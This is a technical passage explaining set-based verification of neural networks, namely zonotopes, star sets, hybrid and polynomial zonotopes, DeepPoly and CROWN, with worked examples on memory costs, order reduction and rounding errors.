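With t = 2.5, the network is robust because the true margin lies in [0.5, 2.5], but the check fails because the zonotope gives a range of [-0.5, 3.5]. With t = 1.5, the zonotope gives [-1.5, 2.5] and the check fails again, this time correctly, since the true margin can be as low as -0.5. The verifier returns a negative minimum in both cases, so its output doesn't show whether the network is robust.

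A failed check still suggests an input to test. The lowest margin occurs at β₁ = β₃ = β₄ = 1, and β₂ can take any value because it has cancelled out. Only β₁ and β₂ describe the input, so the candidate is x₁ = 1 with any x₂. Running the real network on (1, 0) gives y = 2. For t = 1.5, this input is an adversarial example, so the network is not robust. For t = 2.5, the correct class still scores 0.5 higher, but the check remains inconclusive because some other input might fail.

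When verification fails on a larger network, it can be hard to tell whether the property is false or just hard to prove. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, used zonotopes to check whether swapping gender-related words could change a small language model's prediction of a person's income. They certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with 8 transformer blocks, but only 12% for one with 10 blocks, although both models had 88% accuracy. They say the larger model may be harder to verify or may actually be unfair, and they count a sentence as fair only when they can prove it.

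## General polytopes, star sets and constrained zonotopes

In the two-neuron example, the zonotope included y = -1, although a sum of two ReLUs can never be negative. Adding the inequality y ≥ 0 would fix that bound, but cutting a zonotope with an inequality usually breaks its symmetry, so the result is no longer a zonotope. It is still a polytope, a bounded convex set with finitely many flat faces, so a verifier could propagate general polytopes instead. Few do, because with either standard way of storing a polytope, some step takes a lot of computation.

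### Vertices and half-spaces

One can store a polytope as a list of vertices or as a list of linear inequalities, each describing a half-space. Either list can be too long to store even when the other is short. The 784-pixel box from the first section has 2^784 vertices but needs only 1,568 inequalities, while the ℓ1 ball of the same dimension has 1,568 vertices but needs 2^784 inequalities.

| Operation | Vertices | Half-spaces | Generators (zonotopes only) |
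|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a weight matrix | Cheap: map each vertex | Cheap only if the matrix has an inverse | Cheap |
| Minkowski sum | Add every pair of vertices, then discard the interior points | Expensive | Cheap: join the two lists |
| Intersection | Expensive: new vertices appear along the cut | Cheap: join the two lists | Usually not a zonotope |
| Bound in one direction | Cheap: check each vertex | One linear program | Cheap: one sum |

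Half-space descriptions become hard to compute at the first weight matrix W, which usually has no inverse because layers usually differ in width. The image of {x : Ax ≤ b} is the set of y for which some x satisfies both Ax ≤ b and y = Wx, so describing it with inequalities in y alone requires eliminating x. The textbook method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by pairing each inequality that bounds it from below with each one that bounds it from above. This can turn k inequalities into k²/4, and the next elimination starts from the longer list.

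With vertices, the problem is how many there are. Take a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions. Each vertex is the furthest point in some direction w, where every noise symbol β_i equals the sign of w·g_i. So there is one vertex for each pattern of signs that some w can produce. If the generators are in general position, the number of vertices is

2 × [C(m-1, 0) + C(m-1, 1) + … + C(m-1, n-1)],

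where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The hexagon from the first section has m = 3 and n = 2, which gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. With m = 20 and n = 10, the formula gives 524,288 vertices, against 20 stored generators. Inequalities don't help much here. Each choice of nine generators spans a pair of opposite faces, so a half-space description needs 2 × C(20, 9) = 335,920 of them.

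### One piece per activation pattern

An activation pattern records whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. Within one pattern a ReLU layer is linear, so it maps the part of a polytope with that pattern to another polytope. The image of the whole polytope is the union of these pieces. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ExactReach, which carries the full list of pieces from layer to layer. With n unstable neurons, the list can grow to 2^n sets. A linear relaxation keeps just one, as *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) points out.

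In the running example, the diamond of possible (z₁, z₂) covers all four patterns. Its positive quarter, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), stays in place. Two other quarters collapse onto sides of that triangle, and the last collapses to the origin. The union is convex in this case and gives the exact range [0, 2] for y, but usually the union isn't convex. For example, the segment from (-1, 1) to (1, -1) becomes an L from (0, 1) to the origin to (1, 0), which no single polytope can represent exactly.

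The 2^n limit is often far too high for a single layer. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance that researchers often use to test verifiers, has five inputs and 50 neurons in the first hidden layer of each network. Fifty hyperplanes can cut a five-dimensional set into at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with the 2^n limit of about 10^15. That is still a lot of polytopes, and the five remaining hidden layers can divide them further.

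### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set stores a polytope in two parts:

S = {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The centre c and the columns of V work like the centre and generators of a zonotope, but α can range over any polytope, defined by Cα ≤ d, instead of only a cube. Applying a weight matrix changes only c and V, and cutting the set with a half-space w·x ≤ s only adds the inequality (wᵀV)α ≤ s - w·c. Both operations therefore take little computation, and *NNV* (2020) gives this as the advantage of the star-set verifier of that name over ordinary polyhedra. But finding a neuron's range now requires solving two linear programs.

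The exact ReLU step handles one neuron at a time. If neuron i is unstable, the verifier makes two copies of the star. It adds the constraint z_i ≥ 0 to one copy. It adds z_i ≤ 0 to the other and sets entry i to zero in c and in every column of V. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) adapts this procedure to other piecewise linear activation functions. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact star-set analysis on ACAS Xu was almost 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, and over 70 times faster than an exact method by the same researchers that used ordinary polyhedra.

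The approximate ReLU step avoids splitting by adding a new variable for the neuron's output and the three inequalities of Ehlers's triangle relaxation. In the running example, this gives the linear program from the previous section, with its range of [0, 3]. In the ACAS Xu comparison, this version was about 118 times faster than Reluplex.

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images, so convolutional layers can process it directly. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) illustrates max pooling with a 4 × 4 image in which one pixel has the value 4 + α, with α between -2 and 2. The largest other pixel in its pooling window has the value 3. The exact method splits the set at α = -1, where the maximum switches from one pixel to the other. The approximate method keeps one set and adds a variable β for the maximum,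 with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. If every 2 × 2 window had four candidates for the maximum, the exact method could produce 4^N sets for N output pixels.

Linear programs are the bottleneck even without splitting. Tran and colleagues estimate that at 0.01 seconds per program, finding the range of every value in a 224 × 224 × 32 set would take about 10 hours. They therefore first bound each pixel from the ranges of the variables alone, ignoring the other constraints, and solve linear programs only for the cases that remain undecided. They report tighter and faster results than DeepZ and DeepPoly, and they could handle VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. However, the VGG tests used small sets of images derived from known attacks, which are much easier to handle than sets where every pixel varies independently.

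NNV also has a relaxed version, in which a parameter controls how many of the bounds come from linear programs and how many from estimates that need less computation (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026). NNV's developers write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) that it tries the relaxed method first, then a tighter approximation that uses zonotopes to filter out easy cases, and finally the exact method where feasible. Another star-set verifier, nnenum, also moves between levels of precision.

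In *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues study sets in which each constraint on α involves at most two variables. These sets can express more than zonotopes but less than star sets.

### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope keeps the noise symbols in the cube and adds linear constraints on them:

Z = {c + Gβ : every entry of β in [-1, 1], Aβ ≥ d}.

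*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates* notes that such constraints are enough to represent any convex polytope, so constrained zonotopes and star sets can describe the same shapes. Scott and colleagues introduced constrained zonotopes in 2016 with equations instead of inequalities. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) use the inequality form in their verifier, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*.

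For an unstable ReLU with input z and output v, PyRAT keeps DeepZ's parallelogram, including the new noise symbol, and adds the constraints v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z. These cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. For the first neuron of the running example, v₁ = ½(β₁ + β₂) + ½ + ½β₃, so the constraints are

β₁ + β₂ + β₃ ≥ -1 and β₃ ≥ β₁ + β₂ - 1.

The second neuron adds two more. A linear program over the four noise symbols then gives [0, 3] for y, instead of the plain zonotope's [-1, 3].

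In PyRAT, Lemesle and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers instead of solving that linear program, because solvers slow down as constraints accumulate and their rounding errors can make the result unsound. Suppose we want a lower bound on y and know that v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0. For any κ ≥ 0, subtracting κv₁ + κv₂ from y cannot increase it, so a lower bound on the difference is also a lower bound on y. The difference is an ordinary expression in the noise symbols, so the zonotope formula gives its minimum over the cube. With κ = 0 the bound is -1, as before. With κ = ½ the difference is ½y, whose minimum over the cube is -½. With κ = 1 the difference is 0, which proves that y ≥ 0. Every choice of κ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so PyRAT can improve the multipliers by gradient ascent and stop at any step.

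*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses a cruder shortcut. It takes each constraint in turn, sets all but one of the noise symbols to their most favourable values, and solves for the remaining symbol, which may shrink that symbol's interval. It then applies the zonotope formula to the smaller box. On 45 ACAS Xu queries, the shortcut took 277.58 seconds on average, compared with 823.3 for exact bounds, and both versions verified every query. In the running example, however, the shortcut would leave the range of y at [-1, 3], because each constraint links three noise symbols too loosely to shrink any of their intervals.

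How much the constraints help also depends on the size of the input set. Debbas and colleagues used constrained zonotopes to bound the error from low-precision arithmetic in ACAS Xu networks, and compared the results with those of a symbolic polyhedral method from the verifier QEBVerif. For the two smallest input regions, constrained zonotopes gave bounds about 70–85% narrower on average, in 65–80% less time. For larger regions, the polyhedral method gave tighter bounds. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster than the polyhedral method. They also tried up to four constraints per rounding step instead of two. The two-constraint version was 35–46% faster, with bounds less than 0.6% wider.

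Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed another constrained domain, CLAD, in 2026. Duong and Nguyen also develop the verifier NeuralSAT, which combines abstraction with the clause-learning search used by modern logic solvers.

### Zonotopes with binary factors

All the single-set methods so far are convex, so none can reproduce the L-shaped set exactly. Adding noise symbols that can only be -1 or 1 removes this limit:

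Z = {c + Gβ + Hσ : every β_i in [-1, 1], every σ_j equal to -1 or 1, Aβ + Bσ = d}.

This set is called a hybrid zonotope. Each setting of the k binary factors σ selects one constrained zonotope, so the set is a union of up to 2^k constrained zonotopes. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a hybrid zonotope with no binary factors is a constrained zonotope, and one with neither binary factors nor constraints is a plain zonotope.

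A ReLU's graph on [l, u] consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to the origin and one from the origin to (u, u), and a single binary factor can select either one. For a network with N ReLUs and an input zonotope with p generators, *zonoLAB* (2023) gives a construction that needs p + 4N continuous generators, N binary ones and 3N constraints. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so with p = 5 its exact representation has only 1,205 continuous generators, 300 binary ones and 900 constraints, even though the set may have a very large number of pieces.

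But computing a bound takes exponential time in the worst case, because maximizing a score over the set is a mixed-integer linear program in which the solver must choose -1 or 1 for every binary factor. Lemesle and colleagues say their version works only on small networks for now. One possible benefit is that a verifier can build the representation once and reuse it for many input sets.

Letting a binary factor take any value in [-1, 1] gives a convex enclosure instead. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) shows that this replaces each binary generator with one continuous generator, so the total number of generators stays the same. If we relax each ReLU's graph to its triangle, the running example again gives [0, 3]. Keeping one of the two neurons exact doesn't improve the upper bound, because at the input (1, 1) the exact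 neuron outputs 2 and the relaxed one may still output 1. The bound falls to 2 only when both factors stay binary.

A verifier with a limited budget must therefore choose which ReLUs to treat exactly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, rank the unstable ReLUs across all layers by the area of the triangle, -lu/2. They keep binary factors for the highest-ranked ReLUs, up to a fixed limit, and relax the others.

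"Hybrid zonotope" also refers to a different object, a zonotope combined with a box. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses a set of this kind, the CH-Zonotope, where the box has its own vector of error sizes, one per dimension. The CH-Zonotope is an ordinary zonotope with no binary factors, so it can't represent a ReLU exactly. Some of its generators lie along the axes, and it is stored in a way that makes it quick to check whether one set contains another.

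### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of noise symbols. A point has the form

c + Σ (product of powers of α₁, …, α_p) g_i + Σ β_j h_j,

with every α and β in [-1, 1]. A matrix of exponents records which powers multiply each generator g_i. The set can be curved, and multiplying two polynomial zonotopes gives another one.

A curve can follow a ReLU more closely than a line can. For z in [-2, 2], ReLU(z) always lies within ⅛ of ½z + ¼z² + ⅛, whereas DeepZ's line has an error of ½. If we use this parabola for both neurons of the running example, the β₁β₂ terms cancel and

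y → β₁ + ½β₁² + ½β₂² + ¼ + ⅛β₃ + ⅛β₄.

This ranges over [-½, 2½]. The upper bound is better than the triangle's, although the lower one is worse.

Here the range is easy to find because β₁ and β₂ appear in separate terms. In general, bounding a polynomial exactly is hard, so a verifier has to use an estimate. The estimate that needs the least computation treats β₁ and β₁² as unrelated, which gives [-1, 2½], with a lower bound half a unit too low. The number of terms is also a problem, because squaring an expression with p noise symbols can create p(p + 1)/2 of them.

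Polynomial zonotopes are most useful where the network itself multiplies uncertain quantities. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied networks built as analog circuits, where manufacturing differences alter the weights. They modelled each weight as a cubic polynomial in two transistor parameters plus a small error. Every layer then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs, and the same two parameters affect all of them. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the analysis took 3.37 seconds per image, while 1,000 circuit simulations took over 23 hours. The network's normal accuracy was 93%, but its verified accuracy fell from 81% for variations within one standard deviation to 28% within three. The researchers attribute such drops to the size of the variations, not to the verification method.

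### DeepPoly and CROWN

Albarghouthi traces the polyhedron domain to Cousot and Halbwachs in 1978 and describes DeepPoly as a restricted version that limits the number of constraints. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Lemesle and colleagues consider CROWN's domain mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's. Both methods store only two linear inequalities for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound in terms of the previous layer.

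To find the minimum of an output, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its lower bound if the weight is positive and its upper bound if the weight is negative. It repeats this backward through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum over the input box then follows from the signs of the coefficients. To find a maximum, the verifier swaps the lower and upper bounds.

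Substituting all the way back to the inputs can give a tighter bound. In the running example, stopping at y ≤ ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2 and inserting the largest values of z₁ and z₂ gives an upper bound of 4. Substituting once more gives the bound x₁ + 2 from the previous section, which is at most 3.

Working backward doesn't by itself give tighter bounds than a zonotope. If we use DeepZ's two parallel lines for every ReLU, both bounds multiply z by the same slope, so the coefficients are the same whichever line we choose. Only the constants differ, and they add up to exactly the zonotope's error terms. DeepPoly and CROWN sometimes do better, as with the lower bound of 0 in the running example, because their two lines don't have to be parallel.

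DeepPoly can also give looser bounds than DeepZ. For example, ReLU(x) - ½x has the true range [0, ½] when x is in [-1, 1]. DeepZ writes the ReLU as ½x + ¼ + ¼β, so the ½x terms cancel and the result is exact. DeepPoly must choose 0 or x as its lower line, which leaves -½x or ½x. Both give a lower bound of -½.

Any lower line αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound, and α = ½ would have given the exact answer here. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore optimizes these slopes by gradient ascent. DeepZ's slope is one of the options, so if the search succeeds and uses the same bounds l and u, the result is at least as tight as the zonotope's. However, the search repeats the backward computation many times.

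Even without it, DeepPoly can be slow. It needs a separate backward substitution for each neuron whose bounds l and u are required, while one forward pass of a zonotope bounds every neuron. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment with 750,000 queries in which DeepPoly was 8.08 times slower than DeepZ and 9.54 times slower than boxes. Backward substitution has the advantage when a large network has many unstable neurons and only a few output margins need bounds. It then carries one row of coefficients per margin, whereas the zonotope carries one column per noise symbol. This works best if a fast method such as interval arithmetic can supply adequate bounds for the hidden neurons.

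A forward zonotope is also more convenient when the verifier needs the output set itself, for example as the next input in a control loop, or when a property compares several networks. PyRAT's developers say its zonotope domains let it handle such comparisons in the 2026 competition, because the outputs of different networks can share noise symbols. Other verifiers combine methods. Vibecheck, a new entrant, uses zonotopes, star sets and CROWN-style slope optimization, according to Ladner and colleagues.

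## Generator growth, memory and order reduction

A zonotope verifier bounds every neuron in one forward pass, but it must hold the generator matrix in memory. The matrix has one row per neuron in the current layer and one column per noise symbol. It starts with one column for each input coordinate that the adversary may change, and every unstable ReLU adds another.

### The cost of a forward pass

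For a dense layer with n inputs and m outputs, and a zonotope with q generators, Koller and colleagues count on the order of mnq steps to multiply the generators by the weight matrix, mq to find the bounds of the outputs, and m to add the box of ReLU errors. The result occupies m(q + 1) numbers, including the centre.

Generator growth is not a problem for small networks. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and half the neurons in each layer are unstable. By the fifth weight matrix the zonotope has 2,784 generators, so applying that matrix takes 2.8 billion multiplications, compared with a million for an ordinary image. After the fifth ReLU there are 3,284 generators, and storing the generator matrix in 32-bit floats (4 bytes each) takes 13 megabytes.

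The time grows faster than the depth because later layers have more columns to process. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) give the order n²qκ for a zonotope passing through κ layers of width at most n, and n³κ² for CROWN and DeepPoly. If most neurons are unstable, q approaches nκ and the two orders coincide, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the time for all three methods. The zonotope has the lower order when few input coordinates vary and few neurons are unstable.

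### VGG-16 with every pixel perturbed

Memory runs out much sooner on large images. VGG-16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which take up about 0.55 gigabytes. Its input is a 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. If the adversary may change all of them, the input zonotope has one generator for each.

The first convolutional layer produces 64 values at each of the 224 × 224 positions, or 3,211,264 activations. A dense generator matrix for this layer therefore needs

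3,211,264 × 150,528 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.9 terabytes.

The GPUs in the 2026 verification competition had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Ladner and colleagues, so this matrix would fill 80 of the 24-gigabyte GPUs even before the first ReLU. If a tenth of the layer's neurons are unstable, the ReLU adds another 321,126 columns, and the dense matrix grows to about 6 terabytes.

But nearly all of those entries are zero. The layer's filters cover 3 × 3 pixels, so one input value affects at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 activations. Storing only the nonzero entries reduces the 1.9 terabytes to about 0.35 gigabytes, plus some space to record each entry's position. Each new error generator also starts with a single nonzero entry. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier nnenum used less memory in 2026 because it handled sparse operations such as convolutions better.

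The saving fades with depth because each layer spreads every generator over more activations. After the second convolution, an input value can affect 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 activations. By the tenth, each of the layer's 401,408 activations depends on a window of up to 92 × 92 pixels. The nonzero entries from the input generators alone take up over 30 gigabytes, even allowing for windows cut off at the image's border. The errors from earlier ReLUs also spread over more activations with each layer.

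After the convolutions comes a dense layer with 4,096 neurons, where any generator can affect every neuron. VGG-16 has 13.5 million ReLUs in its convolutional layers. If a tenth of them are unstable, about 1.5 million generators reach this layer, and a matrix with only 4,096 rows takes up almost 25 gigabytes. (This leaves out any errors from max pooling.)

Certifying the same network is far easier when only a few pixels are perturbed. With ten pixels, the zonotope starts with 30 generators, and even a dense matrix for the first layer needs only 0.39 gigabytes. At most 10 × 9 × 64 = 5,760 of the layer's activations can vary. The others are constants, so their ReLUs are stable and add no error. Network size is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a query unless one also knows how many inputs vary, which matters for the VGG-16 competition results discussed later.

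### Girard's order reduction

Albarghouthi notes that verifiers in practice limit the number of generators by occasionally removing some. Simply deleting generators shrinks the set, which could then miss real outputs, so order reduction replaces the zonotope with an enclosing one that has fewer generators. The order ρ of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension n.

Girard's method, from the 2005 paper on reachable sets mentioned earlier, reduces a zonotope to order ρ in three steps:

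1. Sort the generators by length and keep the (ρ - 1)n longest.
2. Add up the absolute values of the remaining generators, coordinate by coordinate.
3. Replace them with a box that has those sums as its half-widths, which adds at most n generators.

Suppose a verifier reduces a two-dimensional zonotope centred at 0 with generators (6, 2), (1, 5), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) to order 2. It keeps (6, 2) and (1, 5). The other three add up to 4 in each coordinate, so it replaces them with (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each coordinate still ranges over [-11, 11], but the range of the difference between the two coordinates grows from [-10, 10] to [-16, 16].

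Boxing never widens the range of a single coordinate. The harm appears at the next weight matrix, when a neuron combines coordinates that used to vary together. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure this for a generator g and the next matrix M by

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ - ‖ Mg ‖₁,

where |M| and |g| contain absolute values and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of a vector's entries. If M computes the difference of the two coordinates, this cost is 2 for each of the three boxed generators. The total of 6 is exactly the increase from 10 to 16.

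A box along different axes can lose less. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing the axes by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the discarded generators vary most. In the example, the discarded generators cluster around the diagonal, so PCA gives the axes (1, 1) and (1, -1), and the box along them has generators (4, 4) and (1, -1). The difference keeps its exact range, but each coordinate now ranges over [-12, 12].

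Scott and colleagues use another method, absorption. They write each surplus generator as a combination of n kept ones, then lengthen the kept ones enough to cover it. In the example, (6, 2) and (1, 5) can absorb the other three if both are lengthened by a factor of 11/7.

| Set | Generators | Each coordinate | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zonotope | 5 | ±11 | ±22 | ±10 |
| Girard's reduction | 4 | ±11 | ±22 | ±16 |
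| PCA box | 4 | ±12 | ±22 | ±10 |
| Absorption | 2 | ±11 | ±22 | ±12.6 |
| One box around everything | 2 | ±11 | ±22 | ±22 |

Absorption does so well here because the surplus generators point in directions between the two kept ones. It would do much worse with a surplus generator such as (1, -1). Krsmanović and colleagues therefore box or absorb each surplus generator according to which has the lower estimated cost. In tests on eleven scenarios involving nonlinear dynamical systems, this gave tighter sets than any single method in almost all of them and took about 10% longer on average. They did not test it on neural networks, but they suggest including the inequalities to be proved in M, so that the reduction puts less of its error in the directions that matter for the proof. This would suit robustness queries.

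Repeated reduction is riskier than a single reduction because the errors can compound. If we repeatedly rotate a square by 45 degrees and enclose the result in an upright box, each round makes the box √2 times as wide. After ten rounds it is 32 times as wide as the original square, although rotation alone never enlarges the set. This is called the wrapping effect, and keeping more generators weakens it.

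Reduction also cuts the connection between a layer and the input, because the new box has fresh noise symbols. If a verifier reduces the zonotope inside a residual block, the removed symbols can no longer cancel against the same symbols on the skip connection. Reduction also discards part of the information the verifier would use to pick a candidate adversarial example after a failed check.

For VGG-16, limiting the order doesn't help in the first layer. The zonotope there has 150,528 generators in 3,211,264 dimensions, an order of less than 0.05, and Girard's method cannot reduce the order below 1. Both numbers are so large that the verifier would instead have to keep a fixed number of generators, say 1,000, and store the box around the rest as a single vector of half-widths. That would take about 13 gigabytes, but it would lose most of the zonotope's information about how activations vary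 together.

### Keeping the new errors in a box

ReLU errors already form a box when they first appear. Instead of turning each error into a generator, the verifier can store the set as a zonotope plus a box:

{c + Gβ + diag(b)η : every entry of β and η in [-1, 1]}

The vector b contains one half-width per neuron. At a ReLU layer, the verifier multiplies row i of G and entry i of b by the slope λ_i, then adds the new error μ_i to b_i, so G gains no columns. According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, this combination of G and b goes back to Goubault and Putot in 2008, and Mirman and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2018 with DiffAI, a system for training networks that are easier to certify.

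The image of the box under the next weight matrix W is usually not a box. The verifier uses the least memory if it encloses this image in a new box with half-widths |W|b. The number of generators then never exceeds the number of perturbed inputs. For the ten-pixel query on VGG-16, the verifier stores 32 numbers per neuron at every layer: 30 generator entries, one for the centre and one for the box.

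The drawback is that errors can no longer cancel. In the running example, the two ReLU errors were ½β₃ and ½β₄. Suppose the next layer computes their sum and their difference, and the layer after that adds the two results. With generators, the β₄ terms cancel and leave β₃, with range [-1, 1]. With boxes, the sum and the difference each range over [-1, 1] independently, so the result ranges over [-2, 2].

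The other option is to turn the box back into generators before applying W. This loses nothing, but adds a column for every nonzero entry of b. The CH-Zonotope does this and then regularly compresses the set, an operation its developers call error consolidation. They choose n independent directions by PCA and write every generator as a combination of them. For each direction, they add up the absolute values of its coefficients and multiply the direction by that total. The result has n generators plus the box, however many generators there were before.

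The CH-Zonotope is designed for monDEQs, networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values settle. A plain zonotope would gain generators at every repetition, so L repetitions in n dimensions would require on the order of L²n³ steps. Consolidation reduces this to the order of Ln³.

The verifier can stop once an iteration produces a set that lies inside the previous one, because that set then contains every value on which the network can settle. Checking containment exactly is intractable for general zonotopes in high dimensions. But when the outer set has n independent generators, the verifier can write the inner set's generators in terms of them. The zonotope part is contained if the absolute coefficients for each outer generator add up to at most 1, and a similar comparison handles the boxes and the centres. This check is sound but can miss some true containments. On monDEQs,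 the resulting verifier, Craft, was about 100 times faster than earlier methods and reached 25% higher certified accuracy.

### Batches on a GPU

Applying a weight matrix to a zonotope is one large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. The ReLU step needs only elementwise operations, so a verifier can process many zonotopes at once. This batching helps most when the verifier has split a query into many smaller ones.

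*Out of the Shadows* compares processing one set at a time on a CPU with processing batches on a laptop GPU. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the longest verification time fell from 40.1 seconds to 7.3 with batches of 128 sets, and to 6.9 with batches of 1,024. The share of queries solved rose from 95.7% to 99.5%. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, the longest time fell from 14.7 seconds to 1.5 with the larger batches, and the share solved rose from 83.1% to 89.2%.

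Batching saves time but uses more memory. The generator matrix of an ACAS Xu network never exceeds 61 kilobytes, so 1,024 of them fit easily on any GPU. For the digit classifier at the start of this section, a batch of 1,024 would need more than 13 gigabytes, and the laptop GPU in these tests had only 8. To save memory between batches, the verifier keeps only the bounds of each waiting set in its queue.

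### Working backward

Backward methods such as CROWN avoid storing generators. To bound one output margin, they carry a single row of coefficients from the output back to the input. At the widest layer of VGG-16, that row has 3,211,264 entries and takes 13 megabytes, regardless of how many pixels the adversary can change.

But the hidden neurons need their own backward passes, potentially millions of them here. The verifier can process them in groups small enough to fit in memory, which takes more time, or use looser interval bounds instead.

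The weights and coefficients can also become too large for one GPU's memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using a batch of 2,048 inputs. The run needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients between two GPUs reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes on each.

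Dividing the coefficients among GPUs can loosen the bounds in deeper networks. To limit communication between the GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed some of the hidden bounds with intervals. On the shallowest networks, the final bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. On a network from the 2022 competition with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds were still sound, but they were off by up to 792 and too loose to be useful.

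They also tried dividing only the weights across GPUs and assembling each layer's full matrix just before using it. The bounds matched the single-GPU bounds bit for bit, but peak memory fell by only 34–39% on wide networks. When the verifier also optimizes its relaxation slopes and splits the query into cases, they found that the slopes, stored separately for each neuron, are a bigger memory bottleneck than the weights.

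### Skipping over a wide hidden layer

In some networks, a single hidden layer is far wider than the input and output. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to find interpretable features in language models. It expands a vector of size d_model into a hidden layer of size d_hidden, applies an activation function, and maps the result back to size d_model.

An ordinary zonotope pass would give the hidden layer up to d_model + d_hidden generators, each with d_hidden entries. Multiplying this generator matrix by the output weights takes on the order of d_model·d_hidden² steps. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff describe a one-step look-ahead that avoids building the matrix.

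The trick works because the relaxation depends only on the bounds l and u of each hidden neuron. If the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives those bounds exactly after one weight matrix. The verifier can therefore find every slope λ_i and error μ_i before it propagates anything. It then multiplies the three linear steps together:

M = W_out · D · W_in,

where D has the slopes on its diagonal. M has only d_model rows and d_model columns, and computing it takes on the order of d_model²·d_hidden steps. The hidden errors go through the output weights as a box. The enclosure of the output is M times the input box, plus that box of errors and a constant vector.

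In the running example, interval arithmetic gives [-2, 2] for both hidden neurons, so both slopes are ½. Collapsing the three steps gives M = (1, 0), so the linear part of the output is x₁. The two errors add [0, 2], so the output range is [-1, 3], the same as in the ordinary zonotope pass.

Both time and memory fall by a factor of d_hidden/d_model. With d_model = 768, as in GPT-2, and a hidden layer 32 times as wide, the ordinary generator matrix would take up about 2.5 gigabytes, while each of the two weight matrices takes up 75 megabytes.

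Enclosing the errors in a box does not loosen the bound on any single output coordinate, and Ladner and Althoff need only these bounds to compare a language model's layers with their interpretable stand-ins. The box does discard the dependencies between errors in different coordinates, so a later layer would receive a looser set. The collapse also requires a box as input and a single nonlinear layer. Ladner and Althoff therefore can't apply it directly to the language model's own multilayer blocks. They propagate ordinary zonotopes through those blocks instead, which takes comparatively little time because the blocks are much narrower.

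### Rounding errors in long sums

All these enclosures are sound in exact arithmetic. With 32-bit floats, each addition can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A neuron's range in the VGG-16 example can be a sum over 150,528 generators, and adding them one at a time could produce a rounding error of almost 1% of the total. Typical errors are much smaller, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

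To account for floating-point rounding errors, Singh and colleagues' DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval, which doubles the memory for the generator matrix. DeepZ also allows for different orders of addition, since the order can differ between a GPU and a CPU. PyRAT is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, according to its developers, and also uses GPUs to handle large networks.

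Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is real. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed reference version of the network. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that proposed the counterexample got full points, but the organizers did not use the counterexample to penalize another tool that had reported a proof.

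## How looseness accumulates with depth and width

The enclosures introduce far more looseness than rounding errors do. A zonotope verifier loses precision at each unstable neuron, where it replaces an error that depends on the input with a free noise symbol. It loses more by letting the errors of different neurons vary independently, and still more if it uses order reduction to save memory.

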